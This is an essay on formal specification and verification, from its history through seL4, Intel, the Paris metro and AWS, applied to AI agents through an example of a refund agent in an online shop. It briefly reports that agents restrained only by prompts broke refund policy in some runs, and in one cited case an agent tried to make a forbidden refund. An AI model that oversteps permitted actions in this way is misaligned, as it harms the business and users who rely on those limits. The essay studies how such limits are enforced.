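# Formal specification of AI agent systems and the lessons of its industrial history

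## Formal specification and the parts of an AI agent system

A formal specification states what a system must and must not do, in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Because the meaning is exact, a program can compare the specification with the system, or with a simplified model of it, and report any case in which the two disagree. Formal verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a system or a model of it meets its specification. Both go back to the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out how to prove programs correct. Both are now used in fields from railway signalling to cloud computing, as ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues show in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024).

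An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as looking up an order. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. Some actions are irreversible, and researchers have begun to write formal specifications for agents too. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and split the work into three stages. Specification turns a human requirement into a formal rule, verification decides whether the agent's plan satisfies the rule, and enforcement acts when it does not. They consider specification the bottleneck, because even a sound checker gives false assurance if the rule is wrong.

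### A specification in five lines

Take a pedestrian crossing with one light for cars and one for walkers.

```
State:      cars and walkers, each either red or green
Start:      cars = red, walkers = red
Step A:     if walkers = red, the cars' light may change colour
Step B:     if cars = red, the walkers' light may change colour
Invariant:  cars and walkers are never both green
```

The first four lines form a state machine. In TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems, a state gives the value of everything in the system at one moment, a step is a pair of consecutive states, and a behaviour is a sequence of states. Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that a state machine needs only a starting condition and a rule for which steps may happen. The fifth line is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Two lights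 with two colours make four combinations, and all of them are reachable except the collision.

The description leaves out amber, timing and broken bulbs. Lamport's view is that no model is a completely accurate description of a real system, and that people write each one for some purpose. (The word "model" has two senses in this subject. A formal model is a description that people write. A language model is a trained network that produces text.)

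A test of the crossing runs it one or more times and checks what happened. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that testing can show that a faulty run exists, but never that none exists, because it does not explore all the runs. The invariant covers every run, including those nobody thought to try. A long list of tests is not a good specification either. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (Communications of the ACM, 2015), Lamport argued that it is very hard to deduce from such a list what a program should do in every situation.

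A prose requirement ("cars and walkers must never go at the same time") can also cover every run, but it lacks a fixed meaning. For example, it is unclear whether a walker who is halfway across when the light turns red is still "going". Colleagues can settle that by talking, but a checking tool cannot, and the use of tools is Lamport's main reason for writing a specification formally. Lamport estimates in the same essay that a couple of prose sentences are enough for 95% of the code that programmers write. Formal specifications are for the hard remainder, especially systems in which several things happen at once.

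A prompt, the written instructions that a developer or user gives a language model, shares the ambiguity of prose. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, give the example of a user who wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out the details and gets the flight time from Italy to France. A prompt also has a weakness of its own, because it is an input to the component whose behaviour it is supposed to limit. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gave a shop's agent a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. In one scripted conversation, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make it. Across the retail and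 airline tasks, agents restrained only by the prompt complied with policy 77.4% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% with GPT-5. Newer models may well do better than these two from 2025, but a higher measured rate would still not guarantee compliance in the next conversation.

A formal specification does not enforce itself either. The crossing's invariant, for example, cannot stop a car. Somebody has to verify the design against the specification or install a runtime monitor, which is software that checks each action of a running system against stated properties and may block actions that violate them. Engineers who verify a model of the system still need conformance, which means that the real code behaves as the model allows.

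### Three ways to check

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model for one that breaks a stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. For the crossing, the search visits three states and finds no violation. If the designer forgets the condition in Step B, so that the walkers' light may change at any time, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the property. Here, both lights are red, then the cars' light turns green, then the walkers' light turns green. Some people use model checkers for this feature alone, according to Clarke's part of the Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, *Model Checking*. The difficulty is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations,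 but Emerson estimated in 2009 that a basic checker, which lists states individually, could comfortably handle about a million. More advanced checkers store whole sets of states as formulas. Engineers also shrink the model, checking two or three components where the real system has hundreds. Lamport writes in Communications of the ACM that exhaustive checking is surprisingly effective at catching errors even on such small models.

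Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. One proves the crossing's invariant by showing that it holds at the start, when both lights are red, and that no step can break it, since each light changes only while the other is red. This kind of argument also works for systems with infinitely many states, which a state-by-state search could never finish checking. Programs such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean check every line of a proof and can supply some lines themselves. For a real program, a person usually has to find much of the argument, and even a short program might need a long proof. This effort helped keep the method out of most of industry for decades.

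An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that determines whether any choice of values makes a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. De Moura and Bjørner, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, illustrate how this works with a small formula: *a* is not at least 3, and *a* is either at least 3 or at least 5. The solver first treats "at least 3" and "at least 5" as unrelated true-or-false statements, and satisfies the formula by making the first false and the second true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this assignment because no number is both at least 5 and below 3, and the solver adds that fact to the formula. No assignment then remains, so the formula has no solution. To prove that a rule holds for all inputs, engineers ask the solver for an input that breaks it. If the solver establishes that none exists, the rule holds,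 and if it finds one, they have a concrete counterexample.

### Safety and liveness

The invariant is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A crossing satisfies it even if both lights stay red forever, or if the cars' light keeps changing but the walkers never get a turn. To rule out these cases, the specification also needs a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. Here, the liveness property is that anyone who waits eventually gets a green light.

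*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. When a system violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour, because however long the walker has waited, the light may still change. The paper also proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For instance, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and "it finishes".

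A runtime monitor can detect a safety violation at the step where it happens, or block the step. It cannot detect that the walkers' green light has failed to arrive "eventually" unless engineers add a deadline. A requirement with a deadline, such as "green within 90 seconds", is a safety property. In a formal model, liveness needs a fairness condition, which requires that certain permitted steps eventually happen. Engineers often leave this condition out and check only invariants. Lamport considers that a reasonable place to start because, in practice, errors in which a system does something wrong are more common and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act.

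### What an agent system consists of

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is all the code and configuration around the language model. It passes input to the model, runs the actions specified in the model's output and stores its state.

The language model takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, and nobody has a written definition, formal or informal, from which to work out its reply to a given input. The only way to find out is to run it, and the result of many runs is a percentage. The methods above are poorly suited to such results. TLA+, for example, can express that every behaviour of a system ends in a correct state, but not that 99% of them do. One workaround is to assume that the language model might return anything and ask what the rest of the system would do. Dantas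 and colleagues found a verification tool built on that idea, which treats the language model as an unpredictable oracle inside an otherwise ordinary state machine.

The rest of the system is mostly ordinary software. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness sets up the system prompt and the list of tools, then repeats a cycle. It assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the language model and reads the reply. If the reply is a final answer, the harness delivers it and stops. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, condenses the conversation if it has grown too long, and starts the cycle again. A programmer can read every line of that code, but the order in which the agent will use its tools isn't written anywhere. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses, that order emerges during the run from a context that may contain untrusted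 material, such as retrieved documents and messages from other agents.

A tool call is a structured request by the language model for the harness to run a function. It names an operation and supplies the parameters. The harness passes it to a local function, a web service or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. The function behind the call is normally conventional code with definite inputs and outputs, but the language model learns what each tool is for from a prose description a few sentences long. Small changes in that description change what an agent can accomplish, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026).

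Permissions determine which actions the agent may take automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Developers can write them as a policy, a set of machine-readable rules for who may do what under which conditions. Gertler and colleagues distinguish permissions from sandboxing, the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that an agent can reach, because either can fail without the other. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy something in its own workspace without authorisation, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Software enforces both, whatever the language model outputs. Gertler and colleagues class a sentence in the prompt telling the agent what it may do as context for the language model, "not an enforced permission rule".

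Agents that work together also exchange messages. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) treats these messages as a separate kind of event, alongside tool calls and tool results. The queue or channel that carries a message is conventional software, so a specification can govern who may write to whom, and when. The content of the message is text that one language model wrote and another will interpret, and a specification can constrain it far less.

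The line between a language model and its harness is a little blurred in practice. Companies train language models together with particular harnesses, and some coding agents edit parts of their own harness. The harness also makes a large difference to what a language model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. A specification therefore applies to one version of the whole agent system. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that changing a prompt, a language model or an interface during maintenance can alter behaviour that the developers had already accepted. They sorted 355 papers by stage of development and found the smallest share of contributions in requirements, the stage at which developers decide what the agent should do.

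### A refund agent

Consider an online shop that uses agents to handle refund requests. Each agent has three tools. `look_up_order` returns the shop's record of an order, including the amount the customer paid. `issue_refund` sends a given amount of money back for a given order. `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop has three rules:

1. A refund may not exceed the amount the customer paid for the order.
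2. A refund happens at most once per order.
3. A refund above 200 dollars needs a human's approval before the money moves.

Two worker agents with the same tools take requests from one shared queue.

Researchers test agents on very similar material. The retail agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) works under eight prose rules, one of which is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check has authorised. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asks for an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars, which is over the limit, and the right response is to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. One team of agents did this in 57 of 60 runs, and a second team, with a restricted list of specialists, did it in 54 of 60. The refund tool did not check the amount, so the software did not enforce the limit in any of the 120 runs. The good results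 depended on the language model's choices, and a later version of the model or a successful attack could have led to the full amount being paid.

All three of the shop's rules are safety properties. Two agents that never refund anybody would obey them, so the shop presumably also wants a liveness property that every request eventually gets an answer. The prose rules also leave some cases unclear. Read literally, the second rule forbids a second partial refund even when the two total less than the customer paid, which the shop may not have intended. The third leaves open whether a manager who approves 250 dollars has also approved a retry at 300. And because the second rule applies to the order as a whole, the two agents could break it together even if each issued only one refund.

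## Why formal specification took decades to reach industry

By the late 1970s, researchers had spent more than ten years on methods for proving programs correct, but critics could still say that nobody had verified a single working system. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that verification was bound to fail because it could never give anyone confidence in a program.

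Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Writing down a proof is only an early step. Colleagues listen to it, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate, generalise and use it, finding mistakes along the way. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's, although one of the proofs had to be wrong. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group reached it by another route. The three critics argued that a program verification never goes through this process, because it consists of pages of shallow, tedious steps that nobody will read or reuse, so people can only take it on faith or ignore it.

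The same paper raises other objections that do not depend on readers. Requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other is informal, and no proof covers it. Specifications of real systems are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for instance, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications change daily or even hourly, and a proof about one version of a program may not carry over to another that differs by a single line.

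At least one manager welcomed the article. Pomerantz, writing from a services company in Philadelphia, said in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the article's practical value was to explain why there was no point in looking for formal proofs of the company's programs. Lamport, who also sent a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), has since written that the critics made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought they had offered a choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he conceded that there were quite a few such supporters.

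Of the arguments De Millo and colleagues made, the one about readers has held up worst. They dismissed the idea of a program that would find whole proofs by itself, but once a program such as Isabelle has checked a proof, nobody has to read all of it. People still need to read the statement being proved, which is usually far shorter.

Hall (1990), in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, defended the field by arguing that most of the benefit comes without any proofs. Hall worked at Praxis, which used formal methods commercially. The company had written a 340-page specification of a set of tools for software teams in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. It then produced about 58,000 lines of code from the specification without proving anything. Writing the specification exposed hidden decisions. For example, each task in the system produced documents, so the specification had to state what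 happens to a task when somebody deletes its last document (the task disappears too). Hall thought that a programmer working from an informal description would probably have settled this alone while coding.

Yet four years later, *Seven more myths of formal methods* (Bowen and Hinchey, 1994) reported that the vast majority of potential users had still not adopted formal methods. If specifications without proofs were already useful and affordable, the cost of proof cannot fully explain the slow adoption.

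### What a proof costs

The best-documented figures come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers finished proving it correct in 2009. They used three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. They proved, in two stages, that each description permits only behavior that the previous one permits. Klein (2009) reports 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof script for the theorem prover Isabelle, including libraries and generated proofs.

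| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Designing and programming the kernel, including a prototype | about 2.2 person-years |
| Building proof tools, frameworks and libraries | about 9 person-years |
| Proving seL4 itself | about 11 person-years |

The kernel's proof took about 20 person-years. Some accounts give 25, but Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, says that figure includes design, documentation and programming. The group also says the proof covers 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code and leaves out the code that starts the machine. Printed out, the proof would make a stack about half a metre high.

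Most of this effort went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. In the first stage, invariants took 80% of the work, and showing that the two specifications correspond took the other 20%. An invariant takes a lot of work to prove because every operation of the kernel has to preserve it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

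In the 1970s, a UCLA project to verify a kernel completed 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, according to Klein, and the simplifications that made proof feasible left the kernel about ten times slower. The later seL4 kernel ran at close to the speed of the fastest comparable kernels. Klein estimated that another kernel like seL4 would need 6 person-years of proof, or 8 person-years including design and programming. That total is about twice the estimated effort of building such a kernel in the ordinary way, without proof.

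Other projects have similar ratios. Donaldson (2026), a memoir by a researcher who spent twelve years mainly on formal methods, cites the verified C compiler CompCert, which has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler. Wayne calculates in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that a Microsoft project with more modern tools produced about four lines of verified code per person per day.

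Proving code correct costs more than most companies would pay for ordinary software, so cost explains well why such proofs stayed rare. It does not explain why so few companies wrote specifications, since on seL4 writing the abstract specification took only about one-sixtieth as much effort as the proof.

### Programs that keep changing

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. The seL4 team changed its kernel repeatedly during the proof, so its records provide a test of this claim. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify. A much larger extension changed about 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37%. Re-verification took about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification.

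The "reply capability", a single-use permission that lets a program answer a message, was an awkward case because the kernel creates it on the fly and deletes it straight after use. Earlier invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, and some no longer held. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of work, or 17% of the original proof effort.

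The 1979 claim was therefore too strong, since re-verification always took less work than starting again. But the work a change required depended on how many invariants it disturbed, and a manager can't judge that from the size of the change. Automatic tools have a related problem. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that code already verified in the language Dafny sometimes stopped verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. This delayed releases on one large project.

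A specification without a proof takes much less work to maintain. Hall reports that keeping the Praxis specification in step with the code took less than 5% of the effort of the implementation phase. Skeptics object that customers discover what they want only by using early versions, so any early specification is wasted. Wayne replies that this only delays specification until the requirements settle, and that some requirements are known from the start, because no customer wants software that crashes or loses data. Changing requirements were a good reason to avoid proving whole programs correct, but a weaker reason to avoid writing down a few stable properties.

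### Learning and tools

Hall considered the mathematics of specification easy. Engineers needed a day to a week of set theory and logic, a week or two on the notation, and then an experienced person to consult. Ten days of a consultant's time could be enough for a project. But Hall thought it unrealistic to expect most software engineers to do proofs easily. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than Hall suggests.

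AWS's experience supports Donaldson. Teams there began using TLA+ in the early 2010s and found serious design errors with it. Brooker and Desai recall in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that when the company tried to spread the method, many engineers struggled to learn the language and become productive. The two attribute this to the language's defining feature, which is that it resembles mathematics more than the programming languages most developers know. From 2019, AWS developed another language, P, in which engineers describe a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. Amazon's developers already thought of their services in roughly that way, and teams working on several of its main storage and database products adopted P.

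TLA+ specifications describe state machines, as P programs do, so part of the barrier was notation, and P's more familiar notation lowered it. The evidence is only an insider's account, though. Desai is one of P's designers, and Brooker and Desai give no figures for how many engineers failed with TLA+ or succeeded with P. *Formal Methods Adoption in Industry* (Tyler, 2023) describes similar obstacles at a small business that built formal methods tools for government agencies. The main ones were specialised languages and mathematical logic, and the company responded with graphical tools.

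Universities have done little to help. Brooker and Desai write that degrees rarely include even basic formal reasoning, and that graduates of top institutions find the tools hard to adopt. Hoare made the same complaint almost thirty years earlier in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), at a time when many practitioners had not studied computing at university.

Poor tools were clearly a barrier at first. Hall called the proof tools of 1990 primitive. By the middle of that decade, Bowen and Hinchey were calling the lack of tools a myth, since many existed and some were free. But these tools may still have been unusable on a company's own code. Real programs mix languages, depend on libraries and have complicated build processes, and a research prototype often handles none of this. Donaldson mentions that the company behind Coverity, a commercial program that scans code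 for errors, had to handle the many dialects of C its customers' compilers accepted before it could analyse anything. In Donaldson's view, academic careers do not reward this sort of work much, so researchers tend to leave it undone.

Better tools widened the use of proof. Wayne credits Z3, an SMT solver that Microsoft Research released around 2006, with making simple proofs trivial and some nasty ones manageable. Tools for checking designs have been good enough for longer, and Wayne considers the remaining obstacle to their use social. Engineers can rarely generate code from a design or check existing code against it, and programmers distrust documents that can stop matching the code. Many also assume that their diagrams and pseudocode are enough. Wayne teaches TLA+ for a living and acknowledges the bias this brings.

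### What practitioners report

The available surveys are of limited help in choosing between these explanations because they reached a narrow group. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports two rounds of interviews with seven engineers who used Dezyne, a commercial tool for designing and checking the software inside machines. Their employers included Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The management of Verum, which sells Dezyne, chose the interview candidates, and a Verum employee co-wrote the study.

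The seven interviewees were mostly positive. They said they spent less effort finding defects, and all of them thought formal methods shortened the time to market. Four said the approach scaled well to large systems, usually because they could split a big component into smaller ones and verify each within minutes. All seven found complex algorithms hard to express in Dezyne's language, and a large part of the difficulty was learning how.

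Chiari and colleagues compared these answers with the 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods, which put 30 questions to more than 130 specialists. Its organisers recruited people with close ties to a conference on industrial formal methods, and others they knew personally. When asked whether the quality of complex systems can be assessed without formal methods, 42% of the specialists said yes, compared with five of the seven Dezyne users (71%). The users also put more weight on practical matters such as scalability, and less on theory. Chiari and colleagues describe the comparison as purely indicative.

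Neither sample can show how common formal methods are, or why most companies do without them, because neither includes people who considered the methods and rejected them. Praise from customers picked by the vendor is weak evidence, but their complaints are more informative. People who have invested in a method and like it have no obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulties, so the problems they report with learning the method and with complex algorithms are probably real. The 42% is striking for the same reason, because it comes from people who built their careers on formal methods.

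### Cheaper ways to make software reliable

Hoare, a founder of program proof, admitted in 1996 that the problem of program correctness was far less serious than predicted. Of several thousand deaths attributed to reliance on computers, only about ten came from software errors. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year, and very little of this software had a formal proof.

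Hoare credited methods that other branches of engineering also use. Teams reviewed each stage of a design before starting the next. They planned tests early and reran old tests every time the program changed. They built in extra protection, such as programs that check a system's data and reset anything suspicious. On one kind of system, these programs raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

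The most surprising success was fixing errors as they turned up. Hoare's explanation is that customers follow the same few paths through a program, so errors on those paths show up quickly and programmers remove them. The remaining errors are on paths that almost nobody takes. If users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the program contains roughly 100 × 5,000, or half a million, such errors, and still works well. Leaving them alone can then benefit both supplier and customer.

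Cost also helps explain the delay. Wayne argues that most software needs to be only 90%, 95% or 99% correct, and that getting there costs far less than the last step to full proof. Donaldson left formal methods for fuzzing, running a program on many randomly generated inputs. A tool built by an undergraduate soon found more than 50 errors in compilers for graphics processors, with no false alarms.

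These rivals have limits, as seL4 shows. Before the team began the second stage of its proof, student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. A few student projects are a light test, so heavier use would have narrowed the gap. Hoare's explanation is also weakest for security, because attackers look for the paths that ordinary users never take. Regehr's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* returns to Hoare's question and concludes that the industry is stuck with releasing software and patching it later, while a market for undiscovered flaws grows. Regehr knew of no better way out than full verification of security properties.

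The availability of cheaper alternatives best explains why some companies never tried formal methods, since a firm whose customers are satisfied has little reason to pay for more. Some of the research still reached those companies in a lighter form. Programming languages with strict types let a compiler check that a value stays within its declared limits, and Hoare counts this among the successes of the theory. Regehr adds static analysis, in which a tool searches code for common errors without running it. Both involve very modest formal specifications, and programmers can use them without writing a proof.

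### Overselling

The first myth on Hall's list is that formal methods can guarantee perfect software. Hall blamed supporters for some of this, and pointed out that if people expect perfection, any fault in a formally developed program seems to refute the whole approach. The 1979 critique by De Millo and colleagues gives an example of this expectation, which they compared to the *Titanic*. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

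Claims about cost also need care. Heiser (2009), a set of slides from the seL4 project, describes proof as cheaper than a high level of security certification, putting verification at 6 million dollars and certification at 87 million. The 6 million is the project's own cost, but the 87 million is an estimate that multiplies 8,700 lines by an industry rule of thumb of 10,000 dollars per line. A company that does not need the certificate would more usefully compare verification with ordinary development, and the team estimated that repeating the project would cost about twice as much as ordinary development.

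There is little evidence that such claims kept many companies away. Pomerantz's letter shows that the dispute reached one manager, who seems to have needed little persuading. Wayne doubts that a history of broken promises explains much, because most programmers have never heard of formal methods, let alone their advocates' promises. Overselling probably did more harm among researchers and the few managers who followed the debate.

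### Proving, and deciding what to prove

If proofs took no human effort, engineers would not have to spend person-years on invariants, labor to re-prove a program after each change, or practice for years with a theorem prover. Testing would lose much of its advantage of requiring less work. Language models have already started to reduce this effort. Donaldson expects that if they can repair proofs automatically, the 1979 argument about modified programs will lose much of its force.

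The step from requirement to specification would still be informal. Hall said the main difficulty in writing specifications is making the right connections between the real world and the mathematics, and that this difficulty exists in any notation. One of the Dezyne users described the main problem as "Am I modelling the right thing?"

Wayne illustrates the difficulty with a requirement that sounds complete, "all messages are logged". It might cover every message sent, or only those that reach the system. It also leaves open whether a message may be logged twice or later disappear from the log, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through writing it. Somebody has to decide each point by asking what the organisation wants.

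Writing the seL4 specification took only four person-months, but a kernel is a favourable case because its designers are also its experts, and they were building on a long line of similar kernels. A compiler is easier still, since the requirement is roughly that the translated program behaves like the original. Business software is much harder to specify. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specification of a real-world system is often about as large as the system itself. For something like the railway payroll, most of the specification work would remain even if the proofs took no effort.

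Making proof easier would help a little with this second task, because a failed proof sometimes exposes a mistake in the specification. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these concerned errors in the design or its algorithms. But a failed proof shows only that two descriptions disagree. If the specification and the code contain the same mistake about what people want, the proof succeeds. In the refund example, a proof could establish that the software never pays out twice on one order. The shop would still have to decide how to handle partial refunds, and decide again whenever it changed its refund policy.

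## What the successful industrial cases had in common

Some companies adopted formal methods despite the cost and the difficulty of deciding what to prove. Intel and AMD proved chip arithmetic correct, and the Paris metro operator commissioned formally verified software for driverless trains. Amazon used TLA+ and later P to check its designs. Facebook ran an automatic tool on ordinary code.

### Chip makers after the Pentium bug

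Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, did division by working out two bits of the answer at a time, taking each digit from a lookup table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held the digit 2 held 0, so some divisions came out slightly wrong. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel found the fault in its own tests in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and quietly corrected the design. In October a number theorist, Professor Nicely, noticed wrong results in calculations with prime numbers and emailed magazines about them. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of ridicule it offered to replace them all, which cost $475 million.

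About one random division in nine billion went wrong. Microprocessor Report (1994) noted that this estimate agreed with more than a trillion test cases run by Intel, so a large enough test could expose the fault. But tests on that scale need a finished chip, and simulating a design before manufacture is extremely slow. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley) reports that several thousand computers simulated about 240 billion clock cycles of that later chip before its design went to the factory. The finished processor runs that many in a few minutes.

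Arithmetic also has an unusually short specification. An international standard, IEEE 754, requires each operation to return the result that exact arithmetic would give, rounded by a chosen rule. For division, the chip's answer must equal round(*a* ÷ *b*). AMD, Intel's main competitor, proved a theorem of this form for its K5 processor. *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* describes how the designer of the division algorithm worked on the proof with two experts in the theorem prover ACL2. AMD's K7 carried out division directly in hardware, so the proof had to connect the standard with operations on individual bits. This proof took some 3,000 lemmas (intermediate theorems). Russinoff's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* reports that the first attempts at a proof revealed two design flaws that about 80 million test cases had not caught.

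Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work at Intel, date the company's focus on proving arithmetic correct to the 1994 bug. The work began with a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro. The Pentium 4 was the first Intel chip on which engineers used formal verification on a large scale during design. They produced more than 10,000 proofs and found just over 100 of the 7,855 logic errors recorded before manufacture. Bentley believed that no other check at that stage would have caught about 20 of these errors. Two of the 20, in addition and multiplication, could have led to another recall. The multiplication error affected about one in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of numbers, so a trillion random tests would have had about one chance in 500 million of finding it.

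A manager might still see 100 errors out of 7,855 as a poor return. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain why in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. If a company adds proof to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the errors and get most of the credit. A small proof effort then finds nothing new, and a thorough one finds only a few more errors at great expense.

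On the Core i7, Intel's engineers therefore made proof the main method of checking the execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out its calculations. They kept some basic testing but dropped the usual large campaign of random tests. Each of the cluster's more than 2,700 distinct internal instructions needed a specification. The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time. Kaivola and colleagues judged this to be the same size as an ordinary testing team or slightly larger. The engineers reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week.

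Three errors in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster of the design. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five errors were missed because the specifications were incorrect, and two because the team had not finished the proofs in time. In one case, the specification and the design had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so they matched even though both were wrong.

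### Driverless trains in Paris

The French case began with metro line D in Lyon. The city started work on the line in 1979 and decided to automate it during construction. Atelier B (2021), a presentation by the makers of the tool of that name, describes budget and schedule problems with the automatic pilot, which engineers completed only in 1992. RATP, the Paris transport operator, then chose the B method for line 14, its first fully automated line. Bonvoisin (2016) recalls in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* that Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, had been a software expert on an earlier train-control project.

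In B, engineers write an abstract model of what the software must do and prove that it is consistent. They then add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model still satisfies the one before it. The last model is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work. For line 14, the manufacturer Matra Transport used B only for the software that could endanger passengers, which came to about 86,000 lines of Ada. The company that sells the tool says that nobody found an error in that software after the proof was complete, either in testing or in service, which is an impressive result if accurate.

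Before anyone could use the tool on this scale, RATP, the French railways and a transport research institute had to spend 3 million euros over five years strengthening a prototype. After that, proof took fairly little manual work. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014) reports that engineers on large B projects completed every proof and had to guide between 3.3% and 8.1% of them by hand. On one project with 158,000 lines of Ada, this manual work took 4.6 person-months.

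*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports that the on-board safety software alone for the Canarsie line in New York was larger than all the safety software of line 14.

| Work on the Canarsie line | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Turning requirements into a formal specification | 28 |
| Refining the specification into Ada | 9 |
| Proofs that needed human guidance | 9 |
| Functional testing | 9 |

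Just over half of these 55 person-months went into the specification. On the seL4 kernel, the proof took far more work than the specification. Canarsie's mature tools, and its method of building the program and proof together, probably explain much of the difference. The Canarsie figures also fit the expectation that specification becomes the largest part of the work once proof takes little effort.

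Regulation helped create demand for formal methods. The European railway software standard EN 50128 highly recommends them at its two strictest safety levels. Those levels allow at most one dangerous failure every ten million to one billion hours, which a supplier can hardly demonstrate by testing. But Bonvoisin points out that the standard still allowed suppliers to rely entirely on testing. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the software rules, lets a manufacturer count a proof towards certification in place of some tests. This changes the comparison that troubled Intel's managers, because the manufacturer saves the cost of the tests that the proof replaces.

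### TLA+ at Amazon

No regulator required Amazon Web Services to produce proofs. Its interest in formal methods began with one engineer, Chris Newcombe, who was dissatisfied with distributed systems that the company considered successful. Bugs kept appearing in them, and safeguards that react to a failure cannot restore customer data that the failure has destroyed. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) admit in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* that Newcombe at first ignored formal methods because he believed they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading a paper by Pamela Zave, who had used the specification language Alloy to find serious errors in Chord, a well-known protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy, found it too limited for Amazon's data structures, and eventually came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by Lamport.

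Engineers at Amazon had no time to try TLA+ until the company built DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the copying mechanism, had already written informal proofs and tested it heavily, with simulated network faults and long runs on real hardware. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten machines found that the system could lose data if certain failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the error, and Rath was convinced that more of them would not have found it.

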